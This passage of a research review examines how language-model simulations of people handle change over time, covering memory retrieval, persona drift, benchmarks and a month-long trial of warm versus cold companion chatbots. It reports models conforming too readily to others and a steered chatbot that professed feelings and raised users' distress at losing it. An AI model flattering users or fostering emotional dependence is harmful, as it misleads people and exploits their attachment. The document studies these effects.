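A memory system keeps the full record outside the prompt and selects a few items for each question. Park, Morris and their team built the best-known one for a simulated town with 25 inhabitants, using the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT, whose prompt could not hold everything that happened to a character. Their system stores each event as a sentence, together with the time it happened and the time the system last retrieved it. When a character has to act or answer, the system ranks all of that character's memories:

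score = recency + importance + relevance

Recency is 0.995 raised to the number of simulated hours since the memory was last retrieved, so it halves roughly every six simulated days. Importance is a rating from 1 to 10 that the language model gives the event when the system stores it, with brushing one's teeth near 1 and a break-up near 10. Relevance measures how close the memory's meaning is to the current situation, which software calculates by converting both texts into lists of numbers and comparing the lists. The system rescales each component so that the lowest score becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, adds the three, and puts the memories with the highest totals into the prompt.

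Here are four invented memories for Asha, who has just heard the question "How would you feel if you could no longer talk to the chatbot?" Each cell shows the raw value, then the rescaled one.

| Memory | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Told the chatbot about her father's illness, three weeks ago | 0.08 → 0 | 8 → 1 | 0.5 → 0.57 | 1.57 |
| Missed the chatbot when it was offline, a week ago | 0.43 → 0.38 | 5 → 0.57 | 0.8 → 1 | 1.95 |
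| Discussed a film with the chatbot, yesterday | 0.89 → 0.88 | 3 → 0.29 | 0.6 → 0.71 | 1.88 |
| Made toast, an hour ago | 0.995 → 1 | 1 → 0 | 0.1 → 0 | 1.00 |

If the prompt has room for two memories, it will include the evening offline and the film. Without the recency component, Asha's father's illness would have outscored the film, 1.57 to 1.00, so the decay in recency scores has changed which events she recalls.

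It has not changed how strongly she reacts to them. The illness keeps its importance score of 8 because the model rates each event only once. If a later question mentions her father, the simulation retrieves the memory in its original words and resets its recency to the maximum. The rating prompt contains only the event, so the twentieth warm greeting from the chatbot should score about as high as the first, although a person might barely notice it by then. The model may still write a milder reaction if the prompt shows that an event is three weeks old, but then it is estimating the effect of time from a date, as in the first method.

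Elapsed time alone does not change how the system ranks memories. Another month without new events or retrievals multiplies every recency value by the same number. Rescaling then cancels that factor, so the same question retrieves the same memories in the same order.

The second part of the architecture is reflection, which turns events into conclusions. Reflection starts when the importance ratings of recent events add up to more than 150, which happened two or three times a day. The system gives the model the 100 latest memories and prompts it for three questions that could be answered from them. It then retrieves memories for each question, prompts the model for insights, and stores the insights as new memories. Klaus chose to spend an hour with Wolfgang, a neighbour he often passed in the dorm, when reflection was off, but chose Maria when it was on because the system had stored the insight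 that both of them cared about research.

Reflection is the closest thing here to lasting change. A stored conclusion such as "Asha turns to the chatbot when she is upset" can influence her answers long after the conversations behind it have dropped out of the prompt. But that conclusion is the model's interpretation, and later reflections can build on it. Taillandier and colleagues hypothesize that summaries of summaries may gradually lose what was particular to a character and leave only the model's default personality.

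Park and colleagues ran the town for two simulated days and asked 100 people to rank answers by believability. The full system ranked above versions without reflection, planning or memory, and above crowd workers who wrote answers in character. They didn't compare the characters with real people, so the result is weak evidence of accuracy. Retrieval also failed at times. One character, Tom, remembered that he had to discuss the election at Isabella's Valentine's Day party but wasn't sure there was a party. A simulated participant with the same fault might remember being upset about the chatbot but not that she had used it.

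### Updating a number with an equation

The fourth method keeps a quantity such as tiredness or attachment outside the model and changes it by a rule. A simple rule for attachment is

attachment next week = attachment now + *k* × (*c* − attachment now)

where *c* is the level a person is heading for and *k* is the share of the remaining distance covered each week. With *k* = 0.3 and *c* = 80, Asha's scores over four waves are 20, 38, 51 and 59, close to the 20, 35, 45 and 60 in the original table. With *c* = 0, Ben's are 60, 42, 29 and 21, compared with his real 60, 45, 35 and 20.

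This works only because the values of *c* came from the finished trajectories. At wave 1, a researcher can't tell from the equation that Asha is heading for 80 and Ben for 0. Estimating *c* requires following people over time, which is the study the simulation was supposed to replace. Data from an earlier study might be enough if the new chatbot affects people in a similar way.

The method handles time properly. The rule can lower attachment over a weekend in which nothing happens, and anyone can inspect and dispute it. The best-known rules of this kind describe forgetting, and later sections return to them. The language model's contribution is less clear. If the prompt states that Asha's attachment is 59 out of 100 and the questionnaire asks how attached she is, the answer comes from the rule. The model is useful for things the rule leaves out, such as how she would word a goodbye, and those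 need to be checked separately against people.

Taillandier and colleagues favour keeping lasting quantities outside the model, but they warn of "physics washing", in which a rigorous-looking mathematical framework makes unvalidated simulated behaviour look credible.

### Persona drift

Any method that feeds text back to the model can produce persona drift, in which a simulated participant moves away from its assigned character because of the model and not because of any simulated experience. In the simulated town, Isabella received many suggestions for her party, including a Shakespeare reading, and rarely turned one down. When later asked whether she liked English literature, she said she was very interested in it. In a person this would be social influence, but Park and colleagues thought it might come from the training that makes chatbots agreeable.

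In *Stable Personas*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) measured drift directly. They instructed seven models to play a person with strong, moderate or weak symptoms of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), and also ran each model with no persona. In the first experiment, each model described a typical workday and filled in a symptom questionnaire that runs from 0 to 36. Three language models that were not given the persona then rated the description on the same scale. Across 3,473 separate runs, the assigned persona accounted for 92% of the variation in the self-reports and about 90% of the variation in the ratings. The same prompt therefore produces nearly the same person each time, but because each run starts afresh, this shows reproducibility rather than stability over time.

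The second experiment used 1,370 conversations of 18 turns with a neutral partner who only asked simple follow-up questions. The average scores were:

| Symptoms in the persona | Measure | Turn 6 | Turn 12 | Turn 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Self-report | 28.2 | 28.4 | 28.4 |
| Strong | Observer rating | 17.5 | 15.3 | 14.0 |
| Moderate | Self-report | 16.8 | 17.1 | 16.8 |
| Moderate | Observer rating | 13.2 | 11.7 | 10.8 |
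| Weak | Self-report | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Weak | Observer rating | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

The simulated people kept describing themselves as having the same symptoms while showing fewer of them. For strong symptoms, the observer rating fell by 5.5 points with GPT 5.1 but only 1.6 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Drift may explain only part of the decline. The conversation may also have moved to topics where symptoms don't show, and the raters' scoring may have changed because they judged all the text so far. *LLM-Based Educational Simulation* (2026), a follow-up by the same team, found that more structured conversations produced steadier ratings and that moderate personas were the least stable. If that holds beyond ADHD, simulations are least reliable for people in the middle range, which includes most real people.

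Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, tested whether reminders help. They ran 1,200 conversations of 28 turns in which four newer models played students with strong or moderate ADHD talking to a friend about school. Four language models rated each four-turn stretch on its own from 0 to 54, so the growing transcript could not affect the scores. Without reminders, the average score fell from 27.5 to 7.6, a far steeper decline than in the earlier study.

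All the interventions slowed the decline, but none stopped it. A short instruction to remember the persona slowed the later decline by 22 to 27%, and repeating the whole persona description slowed it by 35 to 38%. The most effective version used a separate model to compare recent behaviour with the first ratings and write a specific correction, such as an instruction to seem more restless. It slowed the decline by 87%, and the average ended at 18.9. The comparison is biased toward this method because the corrections targeted the same questionnaire items that the judges scored. Intervening only when drift appeared worked no better overall than following a fixed schedule.

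One proposed explanation, which Leins and colleagues take from earlier research, is that the persona description influences the model less as the conversation gets longer. If so, the persona's drift over 28 turns, which might take a person half an hour, depends on how much text has accumulated, whereas people change with time and experience.

Taillandier and colleagues propose summarising the problem as a half-life. They would score how well the model keeps to its persona from 0 to 1, with refusals and lapses out of character lowering the score. The half-life would be the first step at which the average score drops to half its starting value. They suspect it depends mainly on how much text the model can read before the system has to summarise it, but they give no measured half-lives. As a loose comparison using a different measure, the ADHD ratings of students without reminders fell by more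 than half within 28 turns.

### Why neither movement nor stability is evidence

Drift towards a model's default answers can look like real change. Suppose a model's default attachment score is 40 and every simulated participant drifts halfway towards it over four waves. Asha rises from 20 to 30, Ben falls from 60 to 50, and Carla stays at 40. If the real scores moved in the same directions, the simulation gets the direction of change right for all three people without representing anything that happened to them. In *Benchmarking Psychological Dynamics in Generative Agents* (2026), models reproduced the direction of psychological change better than its size. Such results call for caution because drift alone can get the direction right.

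The spread of scores can expose this kind of drift. Taillandier and colleagues propose an index that divides the current variance by the starting variance and subtracts the result from 1. The real scores go from 20, 60 and 40 to 60, 20 and 40, so their variance doesn't change and the index is 0. The drifting scores end at 30, 50 and 40, with a quarter of the original variance, so the index is 0.75. But *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 21 simulation studies and found that fewer than half explicitly assessed variance, so most researchers would not notice the drift. Most of the studies that did assess variance found less of it than among people. *Measuring the Behavioral Fidelity of Long-Horizon Human Activity Simulations* (2026) cites a similar result for long records of digital activity, which tended to converge on an unusually positive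 "average person".

A simulated participant whose score doesn't change is no more informative, because the score may be anchored to the prompt. In the ADHD conversations, the models filled in the questionnaire with the persona description still in the prompt, so they could just repeat the description. A simulation built from an interview has the same problem. If Asha said at the start that she could take or leave chatbots, that sentence is still in the prompt in week 4, and the model may answer accordingly, whatever has happened since.

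Fixing one fault can make the other worse, and as Leins and colleagues put it, "stability is not validity". Repeating Asha's original description every week would reduce drift, but it would also keep telling the model that she isn't attached to the chatbot, even though the researchers expect that to change.

### A matched simulation with neutral events

A control can help separate these possibilities. The researcher runs simulated Asha twice, with the same model, description, dates and questionnaires, and the same number and length of sessions. One copy talks to the warm chatbot. The other gets neutral events, such as the word games that the human control group played in the Replika trial. The estimate is then

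effect of the events = change with the chatbot − change with neutral events

If the copy that has the conversations goes from 20 to 45 points and the copy without them goes from 20 to 35, then 15 of the first copy's 25-point gain would have appeared anyway and only 10 come from the conversations. Each version needs many runs, because a single pair could differ by chance.

The two ADHD studies show why this matters. Both used neutral conversations, so they amount to the control condition of such an experiment. Ratings fell from 27.5 to 7.6 over 28 turns of chatting to a friend about school. If a researcher had simulated 28 turns of ADHD coaching instead and seen the same fall, the coaching would have looked remarkably effective.

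If answers change by the same amount in both copies, the change is drift or some other effect of the set-up. If they change in neither, the simulation may be anchored, or the events may have been too weak to affect anyone. A third copy can help tell these apart by including an event that reliably changes people's answers, such as a bereavement in a study of mood. If answers don't change in that copy either, the simulation can't show change, so its stable answers aren't evidence that real people's answers would stay the same. Taillandier and colleagues similarly suggest comparing disturbed and undisturbed runs that start from the same random seeds, mainly to trace how errors spread.

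The subtraction works only if both copies drift equally, but an affectionate conversation could pull a model towards its agreeable default more strongly than a word game does. The researcher can check this with a second kind of neutral event, such as friendly small talk with a shopkeeper. If the two neutral versions give different results, the estimate depends on the choice of control. Even with drift removed, a 10-point difference shows only that the model responds to what the chatbot said, because the calculation uses no data on how real people change over time.

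## Tests of whether simulated people change as real people do

The obvious test is to simulate the participants of a finished longitudinal study and compare the simulated changes with the real ones. Accuracy doesn't work well as a measure here, because a simulation can score highly without predicting any change. For example, if 100 people answer a question and 80 of them give the same answer a month later, a simulation that copies everyone's first answer gets 80% of the second answers right.

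### Better scores than accuracy

Now suppose a second simulation predicts that 30 of the 100 people will change. It is right about 15 of the 20 who did, including the direction, and wrong about 15 who stayed put. It also gets 80 answers right (65 + 15), so accuracy can't tell the two simulations apart. Three other measures can:

| | Copies first answers | Predicts 30 changes |
|---|---|---|
| Answers matched | 80% | 80% |
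| Right direction, among the 20 who changed | 0 | 15 |
| Correlation of simulated with real change | undefined | 0.61 |
| Slope of simulated on real change | 0 | 0.74 |

(The last two rows assume that nine of the 15 correct predictions and nine of the 15 wrong ones were upward.)

Direction is the easiest to explain, but it needs a baseline. Twelve of the 20 movers went up, so guessing "up" for everyone would already get 60% of them right. The correlation shows whether the people who change most in the simulation are the ones who change most in reality. As with treatment effects, it ignores size, which the slope does measure:

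slope = covariance of simulated and real change / variance of real change

The slope should be 1. A slope of 0.74 means that simulated answers move an average of 0.74 steps for each step that real answers move. The slope error is the slope minus 1, so it is −0.26 for the second simulation and −1 for copying.

All these measures can make a simulation look better than it is if it starts from people's real first scores. Moving Asha, Ben and Carla towards their group average gets the directions right, as persona drift did, and gives a perfect correlation with their real changes. The same effect appears in real data, though more weakly, because people with unusual scores tend to score nearer the average next time. A simulation of change therefore has to predict better than a simple rule that moves everyone partway towards the average.

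Noise also limits how well any simulation can do. If scores are equally spread at both waves,

reliability of change = (*r* − *c*) / (1 − *c*)

where *r* is the share of variation in a single score that isn't measurement noise and *c* is the correlation between the two waves. With *r* = 0.85 and *c* = 0.75, the result is 0.4, so 60% of the variation in measured change is noise. Even a simulation that predicted everyone's true change perfectly would correlate only 0.63 (√0.4) with the measured changes.

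### Six simulated workdays

In *Benchmarking Psychological Dynamics in Generative Agents*, Sumer Vaid and Ashley Whillans of Harvard Business School invented 300 employees and simulated six consecutive workdays for each. They drew the employees' Big Five traits from published norms. They then used those traits and published research to calculate each employee's usual level of work engagement, creativity, trust in the team, and psychological safety (feeling able to take risks in front of colleagues). They also chose each day's conditions at random, and one language model turned these into a story about the day.

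Each model being tested then read a description of the employee and the story of one day, and rated the four states as the employee would at half past five. Vaid and Whillans tried 36 models, and 34 completed the task. Because all the models read the same stories, differences between their ratings come from the models, not the events.

The benchmark, PsyDyBench, compares the ratings with published research on real employees. It tests whether traits go with the right states across people, for example whether more conscientious employees are more engaged. The models got the direction of these relations right 84.3% of the time on average, ranging from 75% to 100%. The benchmark also tests whether the day's conditions push an employee's ratings above or below their own average. The models got the direction right for 72.6% of these relations, but the correlations were only about 0.05, compared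 with 0.20 to 0.70 in people. A day's condition therefore accounted for about 0.25% of the variation in simulated ratings (the correlation squared), compared with 4% to 49% in human ones.

The 84.3% concerns differences between people, which the prompt makes easy to reproduce. It gives each employee's usual level of every state, which the researchers had calculated from the traits. A model that repeated the usual level every day could get most of the directions right without using the story. The prompt also gives each employee's typical range, which may explain why 26 of the 34 models divided variation between and within people in about the same proportions as in human data.

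Each prompt contains only one day's story, so Tuesday's rating can't depend on Monday's unless Tuesday's story mentions Monday. This makes the test closer to six separate days than to a week. Vaid and Whillans measured how strongly one day's rating predicts the next, but they treat the result as a rough indication because six days are too few for a reliable estimate.

### Why the daily effects were so weak

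Vaid and Whillans offer several possible reasons. A model may report the average reaction to a day instead of one person's reaction. Training as an assistant may favor moderate answers, and stating the usual level in the prompt may pull every rating towards that level. Some of the signal may also be lost when a condition is turned into a story, and again when the story is turned into a rating.

They tested some of these ideas. Removing the usual level from the prompt raised agreement on direction from 71% to 77% but left the correlation unchanged. Varying the randomness of the model's choices made no difference. Repeated ratings of the same story were nearly identical (reliability 0.97), so random noise in the ratings isn't the cause.

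The fading signal looks like a strong candidate explanation, because all the models read the same stories and the correlations were weak for every model, large or small. If the stories barely reflected a hard day, the models reading them could not have detected it. Testing the models on stories by a second model, or on real people's diaries, would help to settle this.

Vaid and Whillans attribute the weak correlation more to the states themselves. About three quarters of the variation in the four states is between people, which leaves little variation from day to day. When they switched to exhaustion, fatigue and flow, which vary more from day to day, the correlation rose from 0.023 to between 0.058 and 0.075. (Chance alone would produce a correlation of about 0.023 with 1,800 ratings, since 1/√1,800 = 0.024.) But 0.075 is still far below 0.20. A correlation also adjusts for how much a rating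 varies, so low daily variation doesn't by itself make the correlation small.

Larger models were not steadily better. The table shows six of the 34 models and their sizes in parameters (weights). The third column shows how far each model's day-to-day spread was above or below the human spread. A perfect match is 1.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Spread wrong by a factor of | Trait directions right |
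|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-27B | 27 | 1.04 | 80% |
| GPT-5.5 | undisclosed | 1.06 | 80% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 27 | 1.07 | 90% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 | 1.20 | 85% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 70 | 1.44 | 80% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 4 | 1.53 | 100% |

Gemma-3-4B got the direction of every trait right but had the worst spread of all 34 models. Across the models, scores for direction and spread were almost unrelated (*r* ≈ 0.17). No model met more than three of the benchmark's six criteria for realistic repeated ratings, though the criterion for correlations between states uses provisional targets.

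The benchmark contains no real individuals, so it can only show whether simulated employees vary in a generally human way. Vaid and Whillans say that predicting how particular people change is a separate, harder problem that requires longitudinal human data. They add that giving a model someone's measured history raises the overall correlations, but the within-person part stays near chance.

### Sixteen waves of a pandemic

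Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, simulated real individuals. The COVID-Dynamic study had questioned Americans in 16 waves from April 2020 to January 2021, and 1,177 of them passed its quality checks and completed at least eight waves. For each wave, Zhang and Ma built individual simulations from people's demographic details and their answers to some of that wave's questionnaires, then had the simulations answer the questions they had held back.

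To test whether the simulations were sensitive to time, the researchers wrote 12 versions of the prompt for wave 10, which took place in August 2020. Only some included the date or a summary of the pandemic up to then. Some replaced COVID-19 with an invented "BEIGUO pandemic", sometimes with a past or future date. DeepSeek V4-Flash's accuracy stayed between 0.765 and 0.770 across all 12 versions. Two other models were just as steady, while a fourth, gpt-oss-120b, did somewhat worse with the invented pandemic and past dates (0.736 to 0.749). Adding the correct date and context didn't consistently improve accuracy across all 16 waves either.

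The models could usually name the date when asked, so Zhang and Ma conclude that the models register the date but give it little weight. The date may also have had little effect because the prompt already included the person's answers about the pandemic from the same wave. If Asha has already said that she is frightened of catching the virus, the date adds little. Dropping those answers from the prompt would show whether the date matters more without them.

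Accuracy can also stay the same when individual answers change. If a new date turns five right answers wrong and five wrong answers right, accuracy doesn't change.

Zhang and Ma reported accuracy, correlations and the slope of the errors for answers within a wave, but no score for change between waves. One of the correlations is called "within-person", but it compares a person's answers to different questions on the same occasion. The slope relates each error (simulated answer minus real answer) to the real answer. It was consistently negative, so the simulated answers were too low for people with high scores and too high for people with low ones. For this test, the supplement lists tables of accuracy, correlations and checks on the date prompts, but none of change scores.

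Researchers could still calculate change scores, because the human data and the code are public. But each simulation uses answers from the same wave it predicts, so the result would show only whether changes in some answers predict changes in others. That might allow a shorter questionnaire at wave 10, but the study would take just as long, because people would still have to answer some questions at that wave.

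### A panel without dropout

Dates had a much larger effect when Wu, Xi and Xie (2025) simulated American households' inflation expectations in *LLM Survey Framework*. They gave GPT-4.1 the age, gender, marital status, education, income and state of each of 200 respondents to a Federal Reserve Bank of New York survey. They told the model to answer as of a certain date and ignore later events. The simulated median forecasts rose and fell with those of real households. When the researchers extended the simulation back to 1990, its average forecasts had a correlation of 0.84 with those in the University of Michigan's consumer survey.

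To check that the model ignored events after the simulated date, Wu and colleagues asked the simulated respondents about six famous events. For August 2001, none had heard of the September 11 attacks, and for October 2001 all had. But for August 2008, 5% said they knew Lehman Brothers had declared bankruptcy, which it did only in mid-September. Wu and colleagues attribute such answers to news coverage in the preceding weeks, but the coverage couldn't have reported a bankruptcy that hadn't happened. Simulated respondents can also deny knowing about an event that still affects the model's forecast. GPT-4.1's training data runs to June 2024, later than every simulated wave in the study.

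They then used simulated respondents to repeat an experiment by Weber and colleagues, who surveyed 15,000 to 20,000 people in each of ten waves from 2018 to 2023. Some participants learned the recent inflation rate, and others learned the Federal Reserve's inflation target or forecast. The experiment measured how much this information replaced participants' earlier expectations, from −1 (entirely) to 0 (not at all). Both real and simulated respondents relied on the information more when inflation was low than when it was high.

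The match for individual waves was weaker. The correlation between simulated and human effects was 0.62 for the recent inflation rate (ten waves), 0.71 for the target (seven waves) and −0.24 for the forecast (six waves). Across all 23 results, it was 0.31. With so few data points, the true correlation could plausibly be between about −0.1 and 0.6. In later slides on the framework, Wu, Xi and Xie report pooled correlations of 0.22 with a new set of 200 personas and 0.26 with GPT-5.1.

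The simulated effects followed the inflation rate more closely than the human effects did (0.79 compared with 0.57). Wu and colleagues think this is because human surveys are noisier, but sampling noise should be modest with so many people in each wave. The simulated respondents may instead be too consistent, as simulated respondents were in the attitude surveys of Park and colleagues.

The slides call the simulation a balanced panel, "free of drift or attrition", meaning that the sample never changes and nobody drops out. This is true because the researchers reuse the same 200 descriptions in every wave. However, each simulated respondent takes part in only one wave, and the next wave starts afresh from the same description. The waves are therefore separate surveys of people with identical backgrounds, and someone aged 40 in 1990 is still 40 in 2023. The lack of dropout can also be a drawback,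 because researchers running a chatbot trial may want to know who quits and when.

One part of the study does follow the same simulated respondents. After some of them had learned the inflation rate in spring 2018, monthly prompts gave the current month and asked for a new forecast. The effect of learning the rate had halved after three months, was no longer statistically significant after six, and was gone after about a year. The results at three and six months agree with human studies.

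This result comes closest of any here to replacing the wait *D*, since simulating a year of follow-up takes only as long as the model needs to answer. But only the date changed for the simulated respondents between prompts. One of the human studies appeared in 2023, before the model's training data ended, so the model may have learned how quickly such effects fade. The test also covers only one starting date and one kind of information, and it measures only the average effect, so it doesn't show whether the right individuals changed their minds.

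Zhang and Ma's result is compatible with this one. Their simulations already had each person's current answers, while these had six facts and relied on the date for everything about the economy. Journalists and economists have documented the inflation of those years thoroughly, so a model can infer a lot from the date about how the average household's expectations moved. It has no such record to draw on for something new, such as a chatbot released last week.

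### Changing beliefs after hearing from others

*Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (Proma, Druckman and colleagues, 2026) compared real people's changes in belief with simulated changes for the same people. It used an earlier experiment in which participants rated how far they believed a statement, from 0 to 4, then saw other participants' ratings and reasons and could revise their own. Each of the 341 participants did this three times, with statements about immigration or about oil and fuel. Twelve openly available models simulated each participant and received the same ratings and reasons that the participant had seen. The prompts described the participant only by demographic details and the results of a short personality test.

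The simulated changes correlated only weakly with the real ones, and the models changed their ratings more than people did. But each model was revising its own first rating, and even the best model's first ratings had a correlation of just 0.31 with people's. Suppose Ben's first rating is 1, and he raises it after seeing that his neighbours' ratings average 2. If simulated Ben starts at 4, the same neighbours give him a reason to lower his rating. The weak correlation therefore reflects both wrong starting points and wrong reactions. Starting each simulation from the person's real first rating would separate the two.

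Proma and colleagues measured conformity as the correlation between how far a person's first rating was from their neighbours' average and how far the person then moved. The correlation was about 0.32 for people and higher for 11 of the 12 models, reaching 0.55. Eight of those differences were statistically significant. The researchers conclude that the models conform too much, which fits chatbots' tendency to agree with whoever they are talking to.

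Some of the apparent conformity may be randomness, because the first rating enters both sides of the correlation. A high first rating will probably be above the neighbours' ratings, and the second will probably be lower, whatever the neighbours think. Respondents who ignored the neighbours and picked both ratings at random would still produce a correlation of about 0.5 to 0.7, depending on the number of neighbours. The researchers had also set the models to give more varied answers than usual, but the prompt reminded each model of its first rating and its reason, which should have made its ratings steadier. A control run without neighbours would show how much the ratings change anyway.

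The experiment is also weak evidence about change over longer periods, because people revised their beliefs within a single session and each simulated round began without memory of the previous one.

### Values that were wrong from the start

Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026), in *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, followed simulated people through about six conversations each. They based 1,238 personas on respondents to the World Values Survey, an international study of beliefs. Each persona had a position on two scales, one from traditional to secular values and the other from survival values (which put security first) to self-expression values. The personas discussed topics such as the retirement age with partners from other cultures. After each conversation, the system added a summary to the persona's memory that included how the discussion might have affected the persona's values.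 A separate language model then judged which values each persona had expressed.

| | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expressed assigned values in the first two conversations | 44.2% | 44.6% | 32.1% |
| Drifted over the full set of conversations | 1.9% | 3.9% | 6.4% |

More than half of the personas expressed the wrong values from the beginning, and few changed after that. Demographic details seem to be part of the problem. In a smaller test of 82 personas, Atif and colleagues removed these details and kept only the assigned values, and 71% of GPT-4o's personas expressed those values.

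The drift figures probably understate the change, because they compare the first two conversations with the full set, which includes those two. Atif and colleagues note that human values are also stable over time, but they had no human trajectories to compare with their simulation and don't claim that it reproduces how real values develop.

Researchers could easily mistake wrong starting values for change. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the share of personas with both traditional and survival values rose from 10.3% as assigned to 37.2% at the end, while the share with moderate positions on both scales fell from 19.8% to 7.7%. A researcher who used the assigned values as the first measurement would report that months of discussion had made people more traditional and more concerned with security. But most of that shift must have been present in the first conversations, before the personas had much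 experience to react to. Researchers therefore need to measure a simulated person's starting values instead of assuming that the model has adopted the ones in the prompt.

### Very few tests use the same people

Of these five studies, only the one by Proma and colleagues scores simulated change against real change in the same individuals, and it covers a single session. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* comes close, with its matched human participants. No published test appears to do this over weeks or months for simulated participants that researchers build by prompting. (Models trained on long records of real people are a separate case, which a later section covers.)

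In such a test, the model would receive people's wave-1 answers and a record of what happened to them afterwards, but none of their later answers. The researcher would then compare its predicted changes with the real ones, and with the predictions of a simple rule that moves everyone towards the average. About 780 people would be enough for the usual 80% chance of detecting a correlation as small as 0.1 between simulated and real change. COVID-Dynamic has enough participants, but today's models were trained on a great deal of text about 2020, possibly including the study's results.

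Zhang and Ma recommend testing models on periods after their training data ends. In a new study, researchers would collect the first wave of data, have the simulation predict the later waves, and wait for participants to reach them, so the first fair test of a simulation covering one year would take a year.

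## Habituation and dependence: what a month with an AI companion showed

Testing a simulation against a month-long human trial is quicker than testing it against a year-long one, and human results already exist for one month-long trial. Kirk and colleagues posted their chatbot trial in December 2025 and published the data, with up to twenty ratings from each participant. They studied two slow changes, habituation and dependence.

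### Liking and wanting

Habituation is the weakening of a response to a repeated stimulus. For example, people who move in beside a railway soon stop noticing the trains. Psychologists distinguish habituation from tiredness partly because the response returns after a break and a surprise can bring it back at once.

Dependence means continuing to want something, or wanting it more, and being distressed at losing it, even when it pleases less or does no good. A long-time smoker may crave cigarettes but hardly enjoy them. The neuroscientists Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge call the pleasure "liking" and the craving "wanting", and argue that partly separate brain systems produce them. Rats that have lost almost all their dopamine stop seeking food but still lick their lips at a sweet taste. In Robinson and Berridge's theory of addiction, repeated drug use makes the wanting system overreact to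 the drug and to reminders of it, while the pleasure stays the same or fades.

Richard Solomon and John Corbit had proposed a different mechanism in 1974, in which a pleasant experience sets off an opposing reaction that grows with repetition and outlasts the experience. Suppose the pleasure measures 10 points and the opposing reaction starts at 2. The person enjoys a net 8 points and then feels 2 points low. Once the opposing reaction has grown to 7, the same experience gives a net 3 points and leaves the person 7 points low, which gives them good reason to want it again.

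Addiction researchers look for more than wanting. *Frictionless Love* (2026), a study of AI companions, uses six signs: the chatbot takes over a person's life, they use it to change their mood, they need more of it for the same effect, they feel anxious without it, it disrupts their work or relationships, and they try to quit but fail. Kirk and colleagues' main measure of wanting was much narrower. Every Friday, participants rated a single statement, "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week", from 0 to 100. This measure, which they call separation distress, comes closest to the fourth sign, and a high score would not be enough to diagnose addiction.

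### Five strengths of warmth

To control the chatbot's warmth precisely, Kirk and colleagues added a fixed pattern of numbers, called a steering vector, to the model's internal calculations. Multiplying the pattern by 1 produced the version that acted most eager for a relationship. It joked, professed feelings and claimed experiences of its own. Multiplying by −1 produced the coldest version. They also used multipliers of −0.5, 0 and 0.5, with 0 leaving the model unchanged. About 400 people talked to each version.

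A written instruction to be warm would have been simpler, but users can override it by asking for a different style. When simulated users did this halfway through a conversation in a test, instructed models shifted by about 4 points on a 10-point scale, while strongly steered models shifted by less than 0.25.

The study also randomly assigned conversation topics and whether the chatbot had a memory. Half the participants discussed personal matters such as health, work and relationships, and the other half debated British government policy. Half had a chatbot that received summaries of their earlier conversations, and the rest had one that started afresh each day. In a separate study, another 1,506 people from the same pool had one session with the chatbot and answered a follow-up survey about a month later.

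### From eleven points to four

The daily ratings of engagingness ran from 0 (boring) to 100 (engaging). In the first session the warm versions (strengths 0.5 and 1) scored 11 points higher than the cold ones (−0.5 and −1). After that the warm versions lost 0.17 points a session and the cold ones gained 0.19. There are 19 steps from session 1 to session 20, so

gap at session 20 = 11 − 19 × (0.17 + 0.19) = 11 − 6.8 ≈ 4 points

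The warm versions' advantage over the cold ones shrank by 6.8 points, or 62%. Kirk and colleagues call this habituation, but only 3.2 of those points came from people tiring of the warm versions. The other 3.6 came from people coming to like the cold ones more, which habituation doesn't explain. Perhaps people had expected more of the cold versions at first, or learned what they were good for.

Survey fatigue is an unlikely explanation, because it should have lowered the ratings of the cold versions too. Helpfulness ratings differed by only 0.2 points between warm and cold versions, and that difference stayed about the same all month. People seem to have tired of the charm but found the companion as useful as before.

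The topic of conversation produced an even clearer reversal. Personal topics started out 2.6 points more engaging than policy debates, so a one-day experiment would have favored them, but the difference fell by 0.22 points a session. At that rate, the two draw level around session 13, and by session 20 personal conversations are about 1.6 points less engaging. They also became less helpful relative to policy debates, by 0.28 points a session.

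People found the chatbot most appealing at a warmth strength of 0.5. Ratings were lower at 1, perhaps because its displays of emotion put people off. Among the other models the team scored, the median for those released in 2025 was 0.28.

All these slopes come from straight lines fitted through twenty sessions. Habituation often happens quickly at first and then levels off, and it should partly reverse over a break. A straight line can't show whether the warm chatbot was more engaging again on Mondays, after two days without it, but the public data could.

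### Sadder to stop, and less understood

Separation distress was 6 points higher with the warm versions than with the cold ones. It rose by an average of 1.9 points a week in all conditions, or nearly 6 points between the first Friday and the fourth, and it rose faster the warmer the chatbot was. Participants' ratings of how well the chatbot understood them fell by 1.7 points a week, and faster with warmer chatbots, although the warm versions still averaged 10 points higher than the cold ones. People became sadder to stop even as their excitement and sense of being understood declined, whereas in a friendship understanding may grow as excitement fades.

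Most of the rise in distress came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot for good. On the first three Fridays, participants who were sad that the week's conversations were over would get the chatbot back on Monday. Some of the rise may therefore be a reaction to the ending rather than to a month of use, which makes the overall upward trend weaker evidence of growing dependence. This doesn't undermine the comparison between the warm and cold versions, because every version ended on the same day. A group that kept its chatbot for a fifth week would help to separate the effect of the ending from the effect of prolonged use.

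Kirk and colleagues also tried to measure attachment through behaviour. After the last task, they told participants that the servers would be shut down and let them choose between saying goodbye to the chatbot and leaving at once. Pay was fixed, so participants who said goodbye weren't paid for the extra time. Of the participants, 44% said goodbye, and their separation distress averaged 66, compared with 36 for those who left at once. Goodbyes were most common with moderately warm versions but also quite common with the coldest, so the average rates for warm and cold versions didn't differ significantly. At the coldest setting, 16% felt worse about the chatbot afterwards, compared with 2 to 3.5% at the other settings.

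A month of conversations with the AI had no measurable benefit for people's health. The warm versions lifted mood slightly more than the cold ones right after a conversation, though less so as the weeks went on. At the end of the month, they had made no detectable difference to depression, anxiety, loneliness or social contact. People who had discussed personal matters finished with slightly worse emotional health than those who had debated policy, by 0.06 standard deviations.

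### Who wants more while liking less

The researchers also estimated two slopes for each participant, one for liking (engagingness and likeability combined) and one for wanting (separation distress). They then sorted participants by the direction of each slope.

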